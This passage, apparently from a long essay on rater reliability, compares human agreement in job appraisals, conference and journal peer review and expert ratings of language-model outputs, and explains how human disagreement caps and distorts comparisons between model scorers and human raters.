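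Sackett and colleagues took Foster and colleagues' variance estimates and added up all the variance that raters of the same kind share. This came to 67.7% of the variance between employees, close to the new meta-analytic averages, or 52.5% when they also counted differences between individual questions as error. A test that correlates at 0.20 with ratings explains 4% of the variance in those ratings. That is 16% of the predictable variance by Foster's estimate, but about 6% by Sackett's 67.7% figure.

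### Peer review of research papers

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions, chosen at random, to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as chairs in 2014 and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The committees reached different decisions on 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021, when the conference was more than five times as large, and describe it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). Their committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%.

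In 2021, at least one committee accepted 302 of the papers, but both accepted only 99. About half of the papers accepted by one committee were rejected by the other. If the committees had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35% of them. Cohen's kappa for their decisions is about 0.34. This slightly overstates their agreement, because the 882 papers include 118 that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews, and these count as agreements. Without them, the committees disagreed on 27% of the papers.

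Many of the disagreements concerned borderline papers. The area chairs, who recommended decisions to the conference, could mark a paper as one that might move up or down. If a near miss and a weak acceptance count as agreement, the share of split decisions falls from 23% to 16%. But the committees agreed very little about which papers were outstanding. One committee chose 29 papers for special presentations and the other chose 25, and only three were on both lists. Chairs also considered whether a paper would interest a broad audience, so they were partly judging something different from what the reviewers scored.

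The scores themselves can be compared with supervisors' ratings only after adjusting for the number of reviewers. In 2021 the two committees' average scores correlated at 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 afterwards, so discussion within each committee barely increased agreement between them. Nearly every paper had at least three reviews. Assuming exactly three, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.31 for one reviewer, well below the figure for one supervisor.

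Cortes and Lawrence give a higher figure for a single reviewer in 2014. They split each score into a part common to all reviewers of the paper, a constant for the reviewer's severity, and the reviewer's particular opinion of that paper:

score = common quality + reviewer's severity + particular opinion

The estimated variances were 1.28 for the part of a score that reviewers shared, 0.24 for differences in their severity, and 1.27 for the part peculiar to each reviewer. After removing differences in severity, about half of the variance in one reviewer's scores was therefore peculiar to that reviewer, and reliability was 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27), or 0.50. If severity counts as error, reliability is 0.46.

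They regard the 0.50 as consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between the two committees' average scores. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 0.55 describes averages of at least three reviews. If single reviews had a reliability of 0.50, averages of three would have a reliability of 0.75. A correlation of 0.55 between averages of three implies a reliability of only 0.29 for a single review, which is close to the 2021 result. The gap between 0.50 and 0.29 may exist because reviewers on the same committee discussed the papers, which would make their scores more alike without bringing them closer to the other committee's.

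Journal reviewers seem to agree no better. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, combined 70 coefficients from 48 studies of 19,443 manuscripts. The average kappa was 0.17. The other coefficients averaged 0.34, but they included both intraclass correlations and squared correlations. A correlation between raters measures reliability without being squared, so the squared values pull the average too low. A correlation of 0.58, for example, would be counted as 0.34.

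Even when reviewers agree, they may not judge a paper's influence well. Among 414 papers accepted in 2014, Cortes and Lawrence found no significant correlation between reviewers' scores and later citations (0.05). They found a significant correlation among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, and concluded that the reviewers were better at identifying weak papers than the best ones. However, the accepted papers had already passed the same reviewers, so their scores covered a narrower range. Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality.

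### Collaboration, interviews and financial analysis

Globerson, Keeling and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills*, recorded 373 half-hour conversations in which a person worked on a group task with simulated teammates. Two education experts rated how well the person resolved conflicts and managed the project, on a scale from 1 to 4. They could also decline to score a conversation if it gave too little evidence. Both experts rated only about a quarter of the conversations.

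After several rounds of training to align their standards, the experts' kappas ranged from 0.45 to 0.64. These figures measure the reliability of a single expert's rating. They are ordinary kappas for whether there was enough evidence and quadratic weighted kappas for the scores. The weighted kappas cover only conversations that both experts thought they could score, so they exclude disagreements about whether there was enough evidence.

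Gemini, a language model, agreed with the two experts about as well as they agreed with each other. It rated each of the person's contributions 20 times, and the researchers used the most frequent rating for each. They then fitted a statistical model to the experts' scores to turn those ratings into a score for the whole conversation, and tested it on conversations left out of the fitting. The agreement therefore depended partly on the statistical model having learned how these two experts scored.

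The same researchers report much closer agreement on a task with more detailed criteria. Students designed a news segment based on a short story, and each part of their work earned 0, 1 or 2 points under a rubric. The researchers used 100 submissions to improve the rubric and the model's instructions, then tested the model on another 180. The model's scores and the experts' scores had a kappa of 0.66 on individual items and a correlation of 0.88 on totals.

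The 0.88 is the correlation between the model's scores and the experts' totals, so it reflects agreement between people only indirectly. If the model's errors were independent of the experts', a correlation that high would require the experts' totals to have a reliability of at least 0.77 (0.88 squared). Detailed criteria may have contributed to this reliability. Adding up many items may have too, because errors on separate items partly cancel, so the 0.88 is not directly comparable to the 0.45 to 0.64 for collaboration.

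Raters agreed moderately when judging interpretations of interviews. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, had five language models write one-sentence interpretations of excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers. Four trained evaluators rated 60 of these sentences, with three evaluators for each. The ICC for a single rating was 0.55 for accuracy and 0.49 for both nuance and coherence. For the average of three ratings, it was between 0.74 and 0.78, above the 0.70 threshold.

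Both sets of figures may be too high. Han and colleagues used an ICC for consistency, which ignores differences in how severely evaluators rate. But different trios of evaluators rated different sentences, and Tinsley and Weiss would count differences in severity as error in that design.

Han and colleagues also had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judge the interpretations. Its ranking of the five models that wrote them had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the evaluators' ranking. With only five models, a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance 28% of the time. Claude gave 59 of the 60 sentences the highest possible score for coherence, so that score could hardly separate good interpretations from bad. It also tended to mark down sentences that went beyond the speaker's literal words. For example, one interviewer exclaimed "oh my god, that's a lot", which a model interpreted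 as astonishment. The evaluators gave this interpretation 4.89 out of 5, while Claude gave it 2 for faithfulness.

The lowest agreement comes from financial analysis. Mohsin (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP*, asked five language models ten questions about each of 21 annual filings by large technology companies. Five expert annotators rated the answers from 1 to 5 for relevance, completeness, clarity, conciseness and factual accuracy. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from −0.07 to 0.13, and the ICC for agreement between single ratings ranged from −0.08 to 0.12. The experts' ratings of the same answer differed about as much as ratings of different answers.

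Mohsin attributes this to subjective criteria, but the answers may also have been too similar to tell apart. The models' average scores ranged only from 3.92 to 4.08, and Mohsin calculated reliability separately for each model's answers, which removed any differences between models. Tinsley and Weiss's remedy, adapted to this case, would be to have the same experts also rate some deliberately bad answers.

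### Comparing the figures

The table gives each coefficient as its authors calculated it.

| Work rated | Study | Coefficient | Value | Ratings described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of managers | Zhou and colleagues | Inter-rater correlation | 0.57 | One supervisor |
| Performance of other employees | Zhou and colleagues | Inter-rater correlation | 0.68 | One supervisor |
| Conference papers | Beygelzimer and colleagues | Correlation | 0.58 | Average of three or more reviewers |
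| Journal manuscripts | Bornmann and colleagues | ICC and squared correlation | 0.34 | Separate reviews |
| Collaboration skills | Globerson and colleagues | Kappa and weighted kappa | 0.45 to 0.64 | One expert |
| Interpretations of interviews | Han and colleagues | ICC for consistency | 0.49 to 0.55 | One evaluator |
| Interpretations of interviews | Han and colleagues | ICC for consistency | 0.74 to 0.78 | Average of three evaluators |
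| Answers about company filings | Mohsin | Krippendorff's alpha | −0.07 to 0.13 | One expert |

The highest value in the table is for averaged interpretations of interviews, but averaging three supervisors' ratings of a manager would give a slightly higher one, raising reliability from 0.57 for a single supervisor to 0.80. The kappa of 0.45 for collaboration does not show that experts agree less about it than supervisors do about managers, because kappa depends on how often raters use each category. The NeurIPS committees' kappa of 0.34 is twice the average for journal reviewers, but a committee's decision draws on several reviews and a discussion.

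### Agreement and complexity

The best evidence that people agree less about complex work comes from meta-analyses that use the same methods to compare different kinds of jobs. In the clearest case, Zhou and colleagues found a reliability of 0.57 for ratings of managers and 0.68 for ratings of other employees. Conway and Huffcutt also found lower reliability for managerial and more complex jobs. The difference is modest. To reach 0.90, an employer would need to average seven supervisors' ratings of a manager, compared with five for other employees. Even for non-managers, average reliability is slightly below 0.70, so complexity cannot be the only reason that single supervisors miss the threshold. Part of the gap may also arise because companies promote only their stronger employees, which would make managers differ less from one another.

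Studies of expert work differ in many ways, so the effect of complexity on agreement is hard to isolate. *An Instrument for Quality Assurance in Work Capacity Evaluation* comes closer to isolating it because it covers many questions about the same kind of document. Trained reviewers assessed medical reports on people's capacity to work. On the overall criterion, they agreed 47% of the time on average, and the reliability coefficient was 0.39. On 22 more specific items, agreement ranged from almost none to high, with values of 0.09 to 0.89 for Kendall's W, a 0-to-1 measure of how similarly raters rank things.

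The recent studies also used very few raters. A kappa from two experts describes only that pair, and another pair might agree much more or much less, as Szafran's two panels did with the same rubric. Han and colleagues had four evaluators and Mohsin had five, and both groups rated text by language models, which may vary less in quality than work by people. None of these studies tested the effect of complexity directly by having the same experts rate simple and complex work on the same scale, with equally large differences in quality in each set.

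## Why competent raters disagree about complex work

A reliability coefficient measures how much raters disagree, but not why. Two supervisors who hurried through a rating form could produce the same coefficient as two who had each watched the employee closely but in different settings. To tell such cases apart, researchers split the error in a rating into parts and estimate the size of each.

### The parts of a rating

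Classical test theory has a single error term. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, divides that term by source. For managers who rate reports, the division is

score = true score + rater's severity + rater's response to this report + noise

Severity and response resemble the last two terms in Cortes and Lawrence's model of reviewers' scores. A manager's response to a report would recur if the manager read it again, whereas noise is whatever changes between occasions, such as mood or a lapse of attention. Suppose report 6 has a true score of 3.4 and Manager B gives it a 3. B may be harsher than the pool (−0.5), may like this report's plain style more than most managers do (+0.3), and may be tired that afternoon (−0.2).

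If the parts are unrelated, their variances add up:

Var(X) = Var(T) + Var(severity) + Var(response) + Var(noise)

To separate a manager's lasting opinion of a report from a passing mood, a researcher needs the manager to rate the same report twice. With only one rating, the two look the same. The variance that Cortes and Lawrence attributed to reviewers' particular opinions therefore includes any noise in the reviews.

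The average correlations in *Comparative Analysis of the Reliability of Job Performance Ratings* allow a rough breakdown of the variance in supervisors' ratings. Two supervisors' ratings of the same employee correlate at 0.52 and share only the employee's true score. One supervisor's ratings of the same employee on two occasions correlate at 0.81 and also share that supervisor's severity and responses to the employee. So about 52% of the variance comes from true scores, 29% from the supervisor's stable views, and 19% from noise. The two correlations come from different sets of studies, and the noise includes any real change in performance between the two occasions.

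If k supervisors each rate an employee m times, the reliability of the average is

reliability = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(stable views)/k + Var(noise)/(km))

Repeated ratings from one supervisor reduce only the noise. Even an unlimited number of them would raise reliability only to 0.64 (0.52/0.81), below the 0.68 from averaging ratings from two supervisors.

Generalizability theory lets the user decide which parts of the variation in ratings count as error. The two forms of the ICC already let the user choose whether to count differences in rater severity as error. A user may also treat part of a rater's individual response as real information about the person or the work, but psychologists have argued for decades over whether to do so.

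### How much depends on the individual rater

Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000), in *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings*, analysed two datasets of ratings, covering 2,350 and 2,142 managers. Two bosses, two colleagues and two subordinates rated each manager on three aspects of performance, and the managers also rated themselves. Tendencies peculiar to one rater (idiosyncratic rater effects) accounted for 62% of the variance in ratings in one dataset and 53% in the other. The managers' performance accounted for only 21% and 25%.

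Hoffman, Lance and colleagues (2010), in *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All*, found that individual raters accounted for a similar share of the variance, 55% on average, in two large datasets. They disagree with Scullen and colleagues about the variance that raters share. They attribute 22% of the total variance to the rater's position, because bosses tend to share one view of a manager and subordinates another. Scullen and colleagues had put this at about 8%. Hoffman and colleagues argue that the earlier statistical model counts variance due to the rater's position as variance due to performance.

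*Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, by Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues, gives the most detailed breakdown of rating variance for supervisors alone. One sample covered 392 managers at a British manufacturer, each rated by about two supervisors. For a single supervisor's score on one aspect of performance, such as teamwork, 29% of the variance came from differences between managers on which supervisors agreed. Another 34% came from supervisors' responses to particular managers, and 22% came from differences in how severely supervisors rated. Most of the rest came from how particular supervisors scored particular aspects or questions.

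| Source of variance | Scullen and colleagues | Hoffman and colleagues | Jackson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance, as raters agree on it | 21% and 25% | 11% | 30% |
| Rater's position in the organisation | About 8% | 22% | Supervisors only |
| Individual rater | 62% and 53% | 55% | 64% |
| Remaining error | 11% and 18% | 15% | 6% |

Some columns do not add up to 100% because some entries are averages over datasets. Jackson and colleagues had ratings from only one period, so their 6% is not an estimate of noise between occasions. A supervisor's bad mood on the day would lower all the answers on a form and count as part of the individual rater's share.

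Jackson and colleagues estimate a reliability of 0.50 for overall ratings averaged across about two supervisors. By the Spearman-Brown formula, this implies only 0.33 for one supervisor, compared with 0.52 in older studies. Their supervisors therefore agreed much less than those in the older studies, although Jackson and colleagues regard their 0.50 as in line with the 0.52.

### Where the differences come from

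Supervisors of the same employee often see different work. One may watch the employee deal with clients while another watches them organise deliveries, and the employee may be better at one task than the other. In the study of 9,975 employees that dominated the 1996 average, Rothstein found that supervisors agreed more about employees they had known longer, and that this relationship was strongest in the first 12 months. Over time, supervisors see more of an employee's work, but they also have more time to hear each other's opinions.

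Raters agree more when they watch the same work. Jackson and colleagues cite a provisional reliability of about 0.80 for studies in which two raters judged the same person at the same time, in fields such as healthcare and occupational safety. Some of the gap between 0.52 and 0.80 may be because work in these fields can be easier to judge than a manager's.

Performance itself also varies from one setting to another. At assessment centres, candidates carry out several job-like exercises in front of trained assessors. In two studies that Jackson and colleagues draw on, researchers separated out the assessors' individual tendencies and found that between 34% and 38% of the variance in ratings came from candidates doing better in some exercises than in others. Dierdorff and Surface (2007), in *Placing Peer Ratings in Context*, similarly found that the situation systematically affected colleagues'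 ratings of 740 people, beyond the effect of each person's performance.

Raters who agree on the strengths and weaknesses of a piece of work may still weigh them differently. Suppose two managers both give one report 5 for analysis and 2 for clarity, and another report 3 for analysis and 4 for clarity. Manager A gives analysis three-quarters of the weight, so the reports score 4.25 and 3.25 overall. Manager B gives clarity three-quarters of the weight, so they score 2.75 and 3.75, and the ranking is reversed.

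Competent raters can disagree because a rubric doesn't define the quality they are rating. On one form that Jackson and colleagues studied, supervisors rated whether a manager "gives ongoing and constructive performance-related feedback", and each had to decide what counts as constructive. Hoyt and Kerns (1999), in *Magnitude and Moderators of Bias in Observer Ratings*, combined 79 generalizability studies and found that differences in how raters read the scale or evaluated the same person accounted for an average of 37% of the variance in ratings. This share was negligible when raters counted explicit behaviour but substantial when they had to infer a quality.

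Raters may also disagree because the label on what they are rating is vague. *Interrater Agreement of Incumbent Job Specification Importance Ratings* covers 38,041 US federal employees in 61 occupations, who rated how important various requirements were for their own jobs. People with the same job title rarely reached acceptable agreement. Experience, the complexity of the occupation and the abstractness of the question made little difference. The most likely explanation was that a single title covered quite different jobs. If so, many of the employees who disagreed were describing their own work correctly.

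Results depend partly on luck and on colleagues. Suppose a consultant advises a client to enter a new market, and the venture succeeds because the main competitor goes bankrupt. A manager who judges the outcome gives the advice a 5, while one who judges the reasoning gives it a 3. If a colleague built the financial model, a manager who knows this may rate the consultant lower than one who doesn't. Luck can also increase agreement. In experiments, people rate the same behaviour more highly after hearing that it led to a good result, so two managers who know the venture succeeded may agree on a high rating because the competitor went bankrupt.

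Supervisors may also have reasons to misreport their opinions. A supervisor may inflate a score to protect someone's bonus, avoid an argument or help a weak employee move to another department. Inflation lowers the correlation between supervisors when they inflate different employees' scores, or when lenient and strict supervisors rate different people. These motives would help explain why ratings used for pay and promotion are less reliable than ratings collected for research.

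### The dispute over whether disagreement is error

How psychologists classify disagreement affects how well hiring tests appear to work. If a test of cognitive ability correlates at 0.29 with supervisors' ratings, treating all disagreement between supervisors as error gives a reliability of 0.52 and a corrected correlation of 0.40. If part of the disagreement is valid information and the reliability is really 0.69, the corrected correlation is only 0.35.

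Murphy and DeShon (2000), in *Interrater correlations do not estimate the reliability of job performance ratings*, object to the usual practice of treating all disagreement as error. They use "measurement error" to mean random error, but rater effects are systematic. A supervisor who thinks highly of an employee this month will probably still do so next month. They conclude that variance due to raters is not measurement error, and that the correlation between two raters is not a reliability coefficient. Supervisors may disagree because they hold different positions, have different relationships with the employee or have political motives. Murphy and DeShon argue that the correlation can therefore be higher or lower than the real reliability, and they recommend estimating each source of variance with generalizability theory.

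Frank Schmidt, Chockalingam Viswesvaran and Deniz Ones replied in the same journal that the correlation between raters "is the only appropriate reliability coefficient" for correcting a test's validity, because it treats as error a rater's leniency, the halo effect (in which a general impression colours every answer), random slips and passing moods. They regarded two supervisors as parallel tests, like two versions of the same exam, so anything specific to one supervisor's ratings counts as error. They considered whether a supervisor's individual view is well founded to be a question of validity, which should be kept separate from reliability. They also held that a measurement model has little to do with theories of how people arrive at their ratings.

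Murphy and DeShon replied in *Progress in Psychometrics* (2000) that these ideas had once been mainstream but the field had moved on. They considered the parallel-test model less general and less realistic than generalizability theory, and argued that a measurement model should reflect how the scores are produced. The parallel-test model treats two supervisors like two versions of one exam, which fits poorly when they see different parts of someone's job.

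Part of the dispute is about definitions. If an employee's true score is the average rating from all the supervisors in the pool, then one supervisor's particular view is error even if it never changes. Schmidt and his colleagues are right that, under this definition, the correlation of 0.52 describes how well one supervisor's rating can stand in for another's. But a view that counts as error in this sense can still be correct. Suppose that one of the forty managers reads the appendix, finds that the market estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, and gives the report a 1, while the other managers' average is 4.5. The gap counts as error, even though this manager's score is the best of the forty. Murphy and DeShon are right that a low correlation does not show that each rater's particular view is worthless.

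However, their argument does not establish how much of it is valuable. Jackson and colleagues tried to estimate this by assuming, based on assessment centres, that between 34% and 38% of the systematic variance due to raters reflected real differences in performance between settings. They moved that share from error to true score, which raised the reliability of overall ratings for the manufacturer's managers from 0.50 to between 0.67 and 0.69. These figures seem too high, because Jackson and colleagues moved the same share of the variance due to severity. A supervisor's general leniency does not indicate who performs better, unless lenient supervisors happen to manage better people. Applying the 38% only to the variance from supervisors' responses to particular managers gives a reliability of about 0.62.

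LeBreton, Scherer and James (2014), in *Corrections for Criterion Reliability in Validity Generalization*, accepted that about half the variance in performance ratings is error, but argued that ratings this poor should not be the basis for a correction at all. The correction divides a correlation by √0.52, which nearly doubles the share of variance that a test appears to explain. A set of tests that together explain 30% of the variance in ratings would be credited with explaining 58% of the variance in performance. They also showed that applying the usual corrections to several tests at once produces totals they considered suspect.

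Winny Shen and colleagues answered in the same year that 0.52 was still the best estimate to use in the correction. Defenders of the correction argue that unreliable ratings need it most, and that knowing the reliability accurately matters more than whether it is high. The accuracy of the 0.52 estimate has since become the weaker part of their case. With the newer average of 0.65, the same set of tests would get credit for 46%. In *Correcting the Correction*, Putka, Hoffman and Carter (2014) sided with Murphy and DeShon, arguing that individual raters can offer distinct but valid perspectives. To the extent that they do, correcting with the correlation between raters makes a test look better than it is.

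A high correlation between raters is as easy to misinterpret as a low one. Foster, Steel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Selection tests work better than we think they do* that a shared bias against a group of employees raises agreement between supervisors, just as a shared liking for attractive charts does.

### Careless raters, unclear rubrics and differences of judgement

When an employer finds low agreement, the raters may be careless, the rubric may be unclear, or competent raters may defensibly judge the work differently. Each cause calls for a different remedy, and the employer can often tell them apart by changing one condition at a time.

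| What the employer does | If raters are careless | If the rubric is unclear | If judgements differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has raters score the same work again | Their scores change | Their scores mostly repeat | Their scores mostly repeat |
| Has raters share what they have seen | Little changes | Little changes | They converge if they had different evidence, but not if they weigh it differently |
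| Clarifies the rubric and trains raters with examples | Little changes | Agreement rises on new work | Agreement rises only if the rubric settles the weights |
| Asks raters to explain their scores | Their reasons are vague or don't fit the scores | They use the same words for different things | They give specific reasons that conflict |

Carelessness that varies from day to day cannot be the main reason supervisors disagree, because removing all the noise between occasions would raise their reliability only from 0.52 to about 0.64. Repeat ratings do not catch every careless rater, though, since a supervisor who copies last year's form will be perfectly consistent. The pattern of answers may help identify such raters. In *Insufficient Effort Responding on Multisource Feedback Surveys*, Siminovsky (2017) used a statistical model to group raters on three workplace surveys, to investigate whether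 inattention explains some of the problems with this kind of feedback.

Training raters is one way to test whether they disagree because the rubric is unclear. Hoyt and Kerns found that training reduced the differences between raters on scales that require inference but did not remove them. In Jackson and colleagues' second sample, raters took a half-day course with a practice assessment, and only those who passed could rate anyone. Individual supervisors still accounted for about half the variance in overall ratings. There was no untrained group for comparison, so this does not show how much the course helped, but it makes it unlikely that most of the disagreement came from raters not understanding the form.

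When managers share information, a junior manager may change a score to match a senior manager's. The employer should therefore collect the new scores independently and check whether a different pair of raters, given all the evidence from the start, reaches similar scores. Discussion among NeurIPS reviewers would have failed this test, because it barely increased their agreement with the other committee.

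Jackson and colleagues propose an experiment that would separate several of these causes. Every rater would judge every employee in each of several work settings, and some raters would first be trained in a common standard. Differences between settings would count as real differences in performance, and differences between raters in the same setting as error. Disagreement between raters who weigh the same evidence differently for good reasons would still count as error, so the experiment would not settle the whole dispute.

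### When a rubric raises agreement by measuring less

A clearer rubric can raise agreement by helping raters judge the same quality more accurately, or by replacing that quality with something easier to judge. Suppose managers at a consulting firm disagree about how well a report argues for its conclusion. If the firm has them count the sources the report cites instead, they agree almost perfectly, but a weakly argued report with forty citations now scores higher than a well-argued one with ten.

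If raters' errors are unrelated to quality, the cost can be expressed as a product:

correlation of score with quality = correlation of true score with quality × √reliability

Suppose managers' judgements of the argument have a reliability of 0.50 and their true scores correlate at 0.80 with the quality of the argument. A single manager's score then correlates with quality at 0.80 × √0.50, or 0.57. If the citation count has a reliability of 0.98 but its true score correlates with quality at only 0.30, a single count also correlates with quality at 0.30. Averaging three managers' judgements raises the 0.57 to 0.69, but having more people count the citations barely changes the 0.30. Consultants who learn how the firm scores reports can also add citations without improving the argument, which would lower the 0.30 further.

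In *Rater effects*, an editorial on statistical models of human ratings, Eckes (2017) warns that raters can agree closely and still be inaccurate. Eckes distinguishes comparing a rater with other raters from comparing the rater with an external standard. If raters agree because they are all counting citations, only the external comparison could reveal the problem. In practice the standard is usually a set of scores that experts have agreed on, so it could contain the same mistake if the experts also counted citations.

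Fixing the weights in a rubric is a subtler kind of narrowing. If the firm tells both managers to give analysis three-quarters of the weight, they stop disagreeing over the two reports because the firm has adopted A's priorities. This is reasonable if the firm knows that its clients value analysis. But if it chose the weights only to make the managers agree, it has discarded B's view without finding out whether B was right.

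Specific criteria do not always make ratings more reliable, as the reviews of medical reports on work capacity showed, nor do they always make ratings less valid. In clinical examinations of medical students and junior doctors, checklist scores have often risen with experience about as consistently as overall ratings have. Validity depends largely on whether the checklist covers what makes the work good. An observer can tick off many of the steps in a doctor's examination of a patient, whereas the quality of an argument depends on how its parts fit together.

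Raters given separate criteria may also fail to make separate judgements. The manufacturer studied by Jackson and colleagues asked supervisors to rate managers on teamwork, organisational citizenship, focus on results and motivation, with about 16 questions on each. Supervisors' shared view of which areas each manager was stronger or weaker in accounted for only about 1% of the variance in the scores. The supervisors may have been recording one general impression four times, or each manager may have been about equally good in all four areas.

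## What human disagreement does to a comparison with a model

Researchers usually test a model rater by comparing its scores with people's. When the people disagree, even an excellent model cannot match them closely. If two supervisors' ratings of the same employees correlate at 0.52, nearly half the variance in either supervisor's ratings is error, which a model normally cannot predict. A low correlation between the model and a supervisor may therefore reflect the model's errors, the supervisor's, or both. Classical test theory offers a way to separate the two sources of error, but its assumptions often don't hold for ratings of complex work.

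### The agreement ceiling

Call the model's score M and the human rating X, where X = T + E as before. If the human error E is unrelated to M, the two scores vary together only through T, so Cov(M, X) = Cov(M, T). Dividing by the standard deviations gives

correlation of M with X = Cov(M, T) / (SD(M) × SD(X))

Reliability is Var(T)/Var(X), so SD(T) = SD(X) × √reliability, and the formula becomes

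correlation of M with X = correlation of M with T × √reliability

Measurement error in human ratings lowers their correlation with a model's scores, an effect statisticians call attenuation. If one supervisor's ratings have a reliability of 0.52, the agreement ceiling is the square root of that, 0.72. Even a model that reproduced the true scores exactly would correlate with those ratings at only 0.72.

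If a model correlates at 0.52 with one supervisor, its correlation with the true scores is 0.52/0.72, or 0.72. One supervisor's own ratings correlate with the true scores at the same level. A model above 0.52 is therefore more accurate than a single supervisor, but the average of several supervisors may still be more accurate than the model. The table shows how many supervisors would match the model, calculated with the Spearman-Brown formula.

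| Model's correlation with one supervisor | Model's correlation with true scores | Supervisors whose average is as accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.55 | Less accurate than one |
| 0.52 | 0.72 | 1 |
| 0.60 | 0.83 | 2 |
| 0.65 | 0.90 | 4 |
| 0.70 | 0.97 | 15 |

To meet the customary minimum of 0.70 for scoring programs, a model would therefore have to be as accurate as the average of 15 supervisors. But this result is sensitive to the estimate of human reliability. If reliability is 0.65, as the newer meta-analyses suggest, the highest correlation a model can reach with one supervisor is 0.81, and a model that reaches 0.70 is less accurate than the average of two supervisors.

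### Shared errors and the wrong target

If the model's scores are related to the supervisor's errors, the formula gains a second term:

correlation of M with X = (correlation of M with T × √reliability) + (correlation of M with E × √(1 − reliability))

This could happen if supervisors drafted their appraisals with the help of the same model. If the model's scores correlate at 0.50 with the true scores and at 0.30 with one supervisor's errors, the observed correlation is 0.36 + 0.21 = 0.57. The model then seems to do better than one supervisor, though its scores are much further from the true scores than a supervisor's are. A correlation above the ceiling can be a sign of shared errors, but the correlation in this example is well below the ceiling.

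An error that every rater in the pool makes counts as part of the true score. If a model overrates attractive charts, as the managers do, that error raises its score in the comparison.

The opposite problem arises when a model detects something that the humans miss. Suppose that managers' true scores correlate at 0.80 with the real quality of reports, and that a single manager's ratings have a reliability of 0.52. A model that measured quality perfectly would correlate with that manager's ratings at 0.80 × 0.72, or 0.58. A model that reproduced the managers' average opinion would correlate at 0.72 and appear to be the better judge. Correcting for attenuation does not help, because it estimates how well a model predicts the managers' average opinion.

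### Uto's two ceilings for essay scores

A good essay-scoring program can match its target scores more closely than two human raters match each other. Public collections of scored essays often use the average of two ratings as the target, and an average contains less error than a single rating. Developers often treat the agreement between two human raters as the most that a program could achieve, but Uto (2026) shows in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* that this limit is too low.

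Uto derives two ceilings for quadratic weighted kappa. If r₁ is the reliability of one rating and r₂ that of the average of two, they are

theoretical ceiling = √r₂

human-like ceiling = √(r₁ × r₂)

A program would reach the theoretical ceiling if it predicted the true scores perfectly, and the human-like ceiling if it had as much error as one human rater. Both formulas assume that the program's scores have the same mean and spread as the target. With a single-rating reliability of 0.52, the theoretical ceiling is 0.83 and the human-like ceiling is 0.60, so a program that scored 0.52 against the average rating would be less accurate than one rater.

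Uto checked the theoretical ceiling on simulated essays with known true scores, and the estimate came within about 0.01 of the kappa that those true scores achieved. Uto then applied both ceilings to two collections of real essays. ASAP contains essays on eight questions, and ELLIPSE contains essays by English learners, scored on six traits such as grammar and vocabulary. The table gives average weighted kappas.

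| | ASAP | ELLIPSE |
|---|---|---|
| Two human raters | 0.754 | 0.501 |
| Human-like ceiling | 0.805 | 0.577 |
| Theoretical ceiling | 0.926 | 0.816 |
| Program based on BERT, an older language model | 0.752 | 0.538 |
| Stronger published program | 0.817 | 0.685 |

On ELLIPSE, the BERT program's kappa was higher than the kappa between the two raters on five of the six traits, but it did not reach the human-like ceiling on any trait. A developer who compared the program with human–human agreement would have wrongly concluded that it usually outperformed one rater. The stronger program passed the human-like ceiling on all six traits but remained well below the theoretical ceiling. The comparison between the programs is approximate because the stronger program's developers divided the essays differently.

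These programs learned from human ratings of other essays, so they may make the same errors as human raters. Uto warns that if raters share biases, the ceiling for an ideal program may be lower than the formula gives.

### Scoring a machine against estimated true scores

The proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE) estimates directly how well a machine predicts true scores. It is the quantity to which ETS applies its 0.70 minimum. Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020), in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, define it as

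PRMSE = 1 − (mean squared difference between M and T) / Var(T)

Nobody observes the true scores, T, but a model's mean squared difference from single human ratings equals its mean squared difference from the true scores plus the raters' error variance. Developers can estimate that error variance from responses that two people have scored, and subtract it. Suppose that supervisors' ratings have a variance of 1 and a reliability of 0.52, so the true scores have a variance of 0.52 and the errors have a variance of 0.48. If a model's mean squared difference from one supervisor's ratings is 0.60, subtracting 0.48 leaves 0.12, and PRMSE is 1 − 0.12/0.52, or 0.77. Without the correction, the result would be 1 − 0.60/1, or 0.40.

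Loukina and colleagues simulated 10,000 responses, 200 human raters and 25 scoring systems to see how much the quality of the human ratings affects a machine's results. They evaluated one system, whose scores accounted for 80% of the variance in the true scores, against pairs of raters. The system's scores stayed the same, but their correlation with the average of two raters was 0.69 when the raters agreed poorly and 0.86 when they agreed well. PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82. A common way to try to correct for rater disagreement is to subtract human–machine agreement from human–human agreement, which gave results from −0.05 to −0.30 for the same system.

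A stable estimate of PRMSE requires many responses that two people have scored. Loukina and colleagues recommend at least 1,000, or perhaps 500 if the raters' scores correlate above 0.65. With 100 responses and poor agreement, some estimates were about 1.6, which is impossible for a proportion. Few employers have 1,000 reports that two managers have scored independently. The method also assumes that the size of a rater's error doesn't depend on the item, but managers disagree much more about some reports than others.

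PRMSE is also lower when scores are too spread out. If a second supervisor with a reliability of 0.52 were evaluated like a machine, the supervisor's PRMSE would be 1 − 0.48/0.52, or 0.08. Pulling the supervisor's scores towards the mean by the right amount would raise the PRMSE to 0.52 without changing the order of any two employees. Developers often train scoring programs to minimise squared error, which pulls the programs' scores towards the mean. A machine can therefore have a much higher PRMSE than a person without ranking employees any better.

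### Comparing people and models with the same standard

A common mistake is to compare a model with a panel's average rating while comparing the panel's members only with each other. Suppose three supervisors each have a reliability of 0.52, and a model is as accurate as one of them, with independent errors.

| Comparison | One supervisor | Equally accurate model |
|---|---|---|
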